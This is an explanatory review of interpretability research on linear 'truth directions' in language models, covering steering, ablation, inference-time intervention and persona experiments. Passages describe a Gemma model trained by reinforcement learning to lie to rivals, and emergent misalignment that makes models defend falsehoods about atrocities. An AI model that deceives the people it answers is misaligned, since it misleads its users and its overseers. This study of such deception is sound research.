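Adding a direction shows whether it can change the output, and removing it shows whether the output depends on it. Four imaginary models illustrate how either result can mislead. In each, the hidden state contains two numbers, $a$ and $b$, which are both +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The model labels a statement true if its score is above zero. A probe has found $a$.

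| Model | Score | Add 5 to $a$ for a false statement | Set $a$ to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single copy | $a$ | Says "true" | Can't tell true from false |
| Spare copy | $a + b$ | Says "true" | No change in verdicts |
| Unused | $b$ | No change | No change |
| Artificial route | $b + \max(0, a - 2)$ | Says "true" | No change |

The spare-copy and artificial-route models give the same results, but only the spare-copy model normally uses $a$. In the artificial-route model, $a$ affects the score only when it is above 2, which never happens with a real statement. A smaller push distinguishes the two models. Adding 2, the normal difference in $a$ between a false and a true statement, raises the spare-copy model's score from −2 to 0 but leaves the artificial-route model's score at −1.

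Transformers often hold several copies of the same information because attention copies it from one token to later ones. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) measures how much a model's answer to one question influences its answer to the next. In 19 post-trained models, removing one direction at every token position left at most 15% of this influence. Removing it only at the first answer left 16% to 88%, because attention had already copied some of the information to later positions.

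Later layers can also rebuild a direction that an experimenter has removed from an earlier layer. For this reason, *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), which studies a behaviour unrelated to truth, removes a direction at all 80 layers of a model. This reduced the behaviour from 21 to 9 cases in one set of 50, and from 23 to 5 in another. Removing a random direction instead left 19 cases in the first set and 23 in the second.

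If a removal has no effect, the tool may have failed to remove anything. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) checks for this on 116 prompts that Minerva-7B already answered correctly. Removing the direction for the right answer's token made that answer disappear in 99 cases, while removing a random direction did so in 3.

Removing a direction sometimes has an effect even when adding it doesn't. In *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), erasing a direction related to cause and effect disrupted models' internal comparison of paired prompts, but pushing along it wasn't enough to flip their yes-or-no answers. Copying in the whole hidden state from a matching prompt did flip them. A model may therefore use a direction only in combination with other parts of the state, in which case pushing along that direction alone wouldn't reveal its role.

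### Inference-time intervention

In *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), Li, Patel and colleagues made the best-known attempt to use a truth direction to make a model's answers more truthful. They worked mainly with LLaMA-7B, a base model, and paired TruthfulQA's 817 questions with true and false answers, which gave 5,918 question-answer pairs.

Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, and each head produces its own short list of numbers, which the model then adds to the hidden state. Li and colleagues fitted a linear probe to every head's output at the last token of the answer. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best one labelled 83.3% of the held-out pairs correctly. They selected the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and changed each one's output $x$ to

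$$x + \alpha\,\sigma\,\theta .$$

Here $\theta$ is the direction from the head's average output for false answers to its average for true ones, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its outputs along that direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. They chose $\alpha = 15$ and pushed at every token the model wrote.

The table shows percentages before and after the push, except in the last column, which gives the cross-entropy loss on ordinary web text. For LLaMA, Li and colleagues used 5% of the questions to find the directions. For Alpaca and Vicuna, two post-trained versions of LLaMA, they used half the questions at a time and tested on the other half.

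| Model | Truthful | Truthful × informative | Multiple choice | Loss on web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6 → 49.1 | 30.5 → 43.5 | 25.7 → 25.9 | 2.16 → 2.48 |
| Alpaca | 32.7 → 66.6 | 32.5 → 65.1 | 27.8 → 31.9 | 2.56 → 2.92 |
| Vicuna | 55.6 → 88.6 | 51.5 → 74.0 | 33.3 → 38.9 | 2.63 → 3.36 |

These are large gains in truthfulness, but the push also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text. Some of the gain came from more cautious answers, since TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as truthful. The second column accounts for this by multiplying the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. Dividing it by the first column shows that Vicuna's share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%. Stronger pushes produced more "no comment" answers.

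The multiple-choice scores are harder to explain if the push acts on a mark of truth. They measure how often the model gives the true answer a higher probability than the false ones. LLaMA's score hardly changed, although its written answers became much more truthful. With half of the questions available for finding the directions, the score rose to 28.8%. Putting worked examples in the prompt raised it to 32.5%, and adding the push as well had no further effect.

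But a more cautious manner can't be the whole explanation. Li and colleagues applied the same push, without refitting, to three other sets of questions on which the model again ranked given answers. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6% to 91.1% on trivia and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU. Pushing along random directions barely changed the TruthfulQA score, so the direction matters. Directions for a cautious or contradicting tone would have been a more demanding control.

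The bigger problem is that a push of fifteen standard deviations takes a head's output far outside its usual range, so the push could be working by an artificial route that the model doesn't normally use. Li and colleagues do not claim to know how the push works inside the model.

### Later attempts to steer towards truth

Later work has found that steering models toward truthfulness can work but is fragile. *LinEAS* (2025) reports that two newer methods, each given 1,024 examples, raised TruthfulQA accuracy by up to almost 5% when measured by whether the right answer ranks first, and by up to almost 7% when measured by the total probability of the right answers. With 32 examples, the older of the two methods made two Qwen models less accurate than they were without steering. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) points out that steering every response equally strongly can spoil answers that were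 already correct, and gets better TruthfulQA scores by adjusting the strength for each response.

Steering can also strengthen a tendency that only sometimes produces true answers. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) tests methods for making models rely on the text in the prompt instead of outdated information they had memorized. Accuracy rose when the text contained updated facts, but every method significantly reduced accuracy when the text was a distraction. The models had become more likely to follow the text whether or not it was relevant.

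Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, propose that "correctness" directions mostly track which answer the model already prefers. They measure this preference by adding up, for each possible answer, the probabilities of all the ways the model could write it. In the base version of Gemma-3-4B, they built a single vector to favour correct answers and added it to the model's activations on questions about social bias and safety. The vector favoured whichever answer the model already leaned towards, even when that answer was wrong.

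Suppose the push from the vector squares the odds between two answers. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 70%, the odds go from 7 to 3 up to 49 to 9, which raises that probability to 84%. If the model gives 70% to the wrong answer, the same push raises the wrong answer to 84%. When the model is usually right, the push could therefore raise the average probability of the right answer even if the vector has nothing to do with truth.

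Yu and colleagues trained some probes only on pairs of wrong answers, labelling the answer to which the model assigned the higher probability as the better one. On multiple-choice science questions, these probes still identified right answers more often than a baseline that used the average log-probability of each answer's tokens.

This account is probably incomplete. Yu and colleagues also found that a "correct minus wrong" vector nearly reverses when it is computed from questions where the model prefers the wrong answer. LLaMA-7B ranked a false answer first on about three quarters of TruthfulQA. A direction computed from such questions might therefore favour less probable answers, which would help with misconceptions but lower the score on trivia, where the model was right 90% of the time. But Li and colleagues' push slightly improved the trivia score. This suggests that their directions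 reflected more than the model's existing preference, though the comparison is indirect because the models and methods differ.

If a direction marks correctness, pushing the model along it towards "correct" and towards "wrong" should have opposite effects. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei found that the effects depended on the size of the push, not its sign, and that the few answers that changed mostly came from the same handful of borderline questions.

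### A scholar from 1500

*Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them* (Ghosh, 2026) offers the most direct evidence that truth directions have little effect on a model's answers, at least in role-play. Ghosh asked models from four families, Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo, to take on the persona of a European scholar living in 1500. With the persona, the models said that 41% to 89% of the falsehoods people believed in 1500 were true, compared with 3% to 6% without it. Truth-probe readings for these falsehoods also moved towards "true".

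If the persona changed the answers by changing the truth reading, removing the truth directions should mostly undo its effect. Removing them reduced the effect by only 0% to 13%. For example, if the persona raised a model's endorsement of falsehoods from 5% to 65%, even a 13% reduction in that 60-point effect would leave the model endorsing about 57% of them.

Ghosh concludes that the persona works mainly through some other feature at the position where the model produces its answer. A truth probe at that position correlated with the answer at 0.82 to 0.94, but its direction accounted for only 1% to 18% of the persona's effect. Results were similar when the models wrote full sentences, and with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute. Ghosh is fairly confident of the effect in at least these four model families but less certain of the mechanism. The study used only linear probes,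 so a nonlinear copy of the same information could have survived the removal.

The experiment also tests a narrower claim than the use reading. It tests whether the *persona's influence* passes through the truth directions, rather than whether the model's ordinary answers depend on them. If an actor playing a scholar from 1500 lost their own opinions about astronomy, their lines would hardly change, but what they said after the play would. A test of the use reading would remove the directions while the model answers in its usual voice, and check whether it still separates true statements from false ones.

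### What it means that the probe follows the persona

Ghosh's result raises doubts about what the probe measures. Researchers usually fit truth probes on plain statements, where what is true and what an ordinary speaker would say are nearly always the same. A probe fitted on these statements could be measuring either one, and giving the model a persona makes the two differ.

Dylan Jayabahu's *The Truth Was Never Gone* demonstrates this ambiguity with a game. A model sees a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the expected answer always match. Jayabahu fitted a truth probe only on those cases and tested it on a version of Gemma-2-9B that reinforcement learning had trained to lie to every rival. On the rival cases, the probe's AUROC for truth at the last layer was 0.006, so it ranked the cases almost perfectly by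 the expected lie. A second probe, fitted on both allies and rivals, scored 1.000 for truth. The hidden states therefore still contained the true bit, but this may only have been a copy retained from the prompt.

By analogy, Ghosh's probes may partly track what the current speaker would assert. The persona may instead change how the model represents the facts. Benjamin Sturgeon, David Africa and Sid Black looked for such a change in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*. They placed probe readings on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. Fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B to play historical figures raised the reading by only 0.05 for falsehoods the figures had believed. These falsehoods still scored higher than other falsehoods on the same topics, so the persona had some effect on the probe. These findings are compatible with Ghosh's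 if a persona moves readings towards "true" but usually not all the way.

Sturgeon and colleagues also tested how firmly the models held to these falsehoods. They put a false claim in the model's previous turn and then challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The fine-tuned Llama models defended the figures' false beliefs 14% of the time, compared with 65% for true claims that people of the period also accepted.

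Some training affected more than the model's answers. Sturgeon and colleagues also studied emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, makes a model misbehave more widely. In Llama, this training raised the probe reading for falsehoods about historical atrocities and their perpetrators by 0.28, and the model defended 56% of the false claims in a broader set. Playing a part therefore seems to differ from a change in what the model represents as true, although both can produce the same false sentence. Among the role-playing models, a statement's probe reading also weakly predicted whether the model would defend it. We would expect this correlation if the model used the internal state behind the reading, but the correlation can't show that it does.

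### Four standards for calling a state a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein treat belief as a matter of degree, so a truth direction can meet some of their four standards better than others.

*Accuracy* requires readings to be mostly right on subjects where the model should have true beliefs. Someone interpreting an unknown language likewise starts with simple subjects, such as the weather. Truth directions meet this standard well for familiar facts. But a usable test needs settled facts, and true statements about settled facts are usually also widely accepted or easy to look up.

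*Coherence* requires the readings to fit together. A model that represents "The cup is to the right of the dog" as true should do the same for "The dog is to the left of the cup", and the readings should also work for sentences with "not" and "and". The evidence is mixed. Good probes in capable models handle negation, but typing errors and translation weaken the separation between true and false sentences. Coherence also doesn't show that the readings track truth, because a scholar from 1500 could have held coherent opinions that were partly false.

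*Uniformity* requires one reading method to work across subjects. A direction that meant "true" for cities and "false" for sums would fail, but a method that used different layers for different kinds of sentence could still pass. Truth directions do fairly well on short factual statements and badly on counting tasks and on answers that a model changes to please a user. Herrmann and Levinstein adopt this standard partly for practical reasons.

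The *use* standard requires the model to rely on the state as an agent relies on a belief. The best evidence that models meet it comes from two studies. Marks and Tegmark derived a direction from sentences about cities that nearly reversed the model's verdicts on Spanish vocabulary, and Ravfogel and colleagues pushed a model towards correct answers. But the most general direction that Ying and colleagues found slightly weakened the preference for correct answers. The standard is hard to test because belief doesn't determine behaviour by itself. A liar needs to know what is true as much as an honest speaker does, but uses that knowledge to say something false.

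Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a model's beliefs should also remain stable during a conversation. Ghosh's result makes this question more pressing, because people don't normally change their beliefs about the solar system when someone asks them to play a role.

### An experiment that would settle use

In most interventions, experimenters ask the model whether a statement is true, so a direction that only prepares the model to output the word "true" would pass. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest a less direct test, in which the model advises someone who is leaving the house in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The experimenter pushes the model's internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false". If the model then recommends the newspaper, it has used the changed state as a premise without being asked to judge the sentence.

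A second test uses the difference between honest speakers and liars. The experimenter pushes the model's internal states for false statements towards "true" and asks the model whether each statement is true, once with instructions to be honest and once with instructions to lie. The push should come at the end of the statement, before the model prepares its answer.

| What the direction does | Effect on "yes" when honest | Effect on "yes" when lying |
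|---|---|---|
| Marks truth, and the model uses it | More likely | Less likely |
| Prepares the answer "yes" | More likely | More likely |
| Nothing | No change | No change |

The direction should come from kinds of statement other than those being tested, and the push should be no larger than the normal difference between true and false statements. Pushing true statements in the opposite direction should have the opposite effects. The test should include true statements to which the model assigns a low probability, to rule out Yu and colleagues' explanation. Pushes towards plausibility or a cautious tone would be better controls than random pushes.

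The experimenter should then remove the direction at every layer and token position, and fit a new probe to check whether a copy of the information it carried remains. If no copy remains and the model still answers as well as before, its answers don't depend on that information. If its accuracy falls towards chance under both sets of instructions, while its unrelated abilities survive, its answers did depend on that information, at least for those statements.
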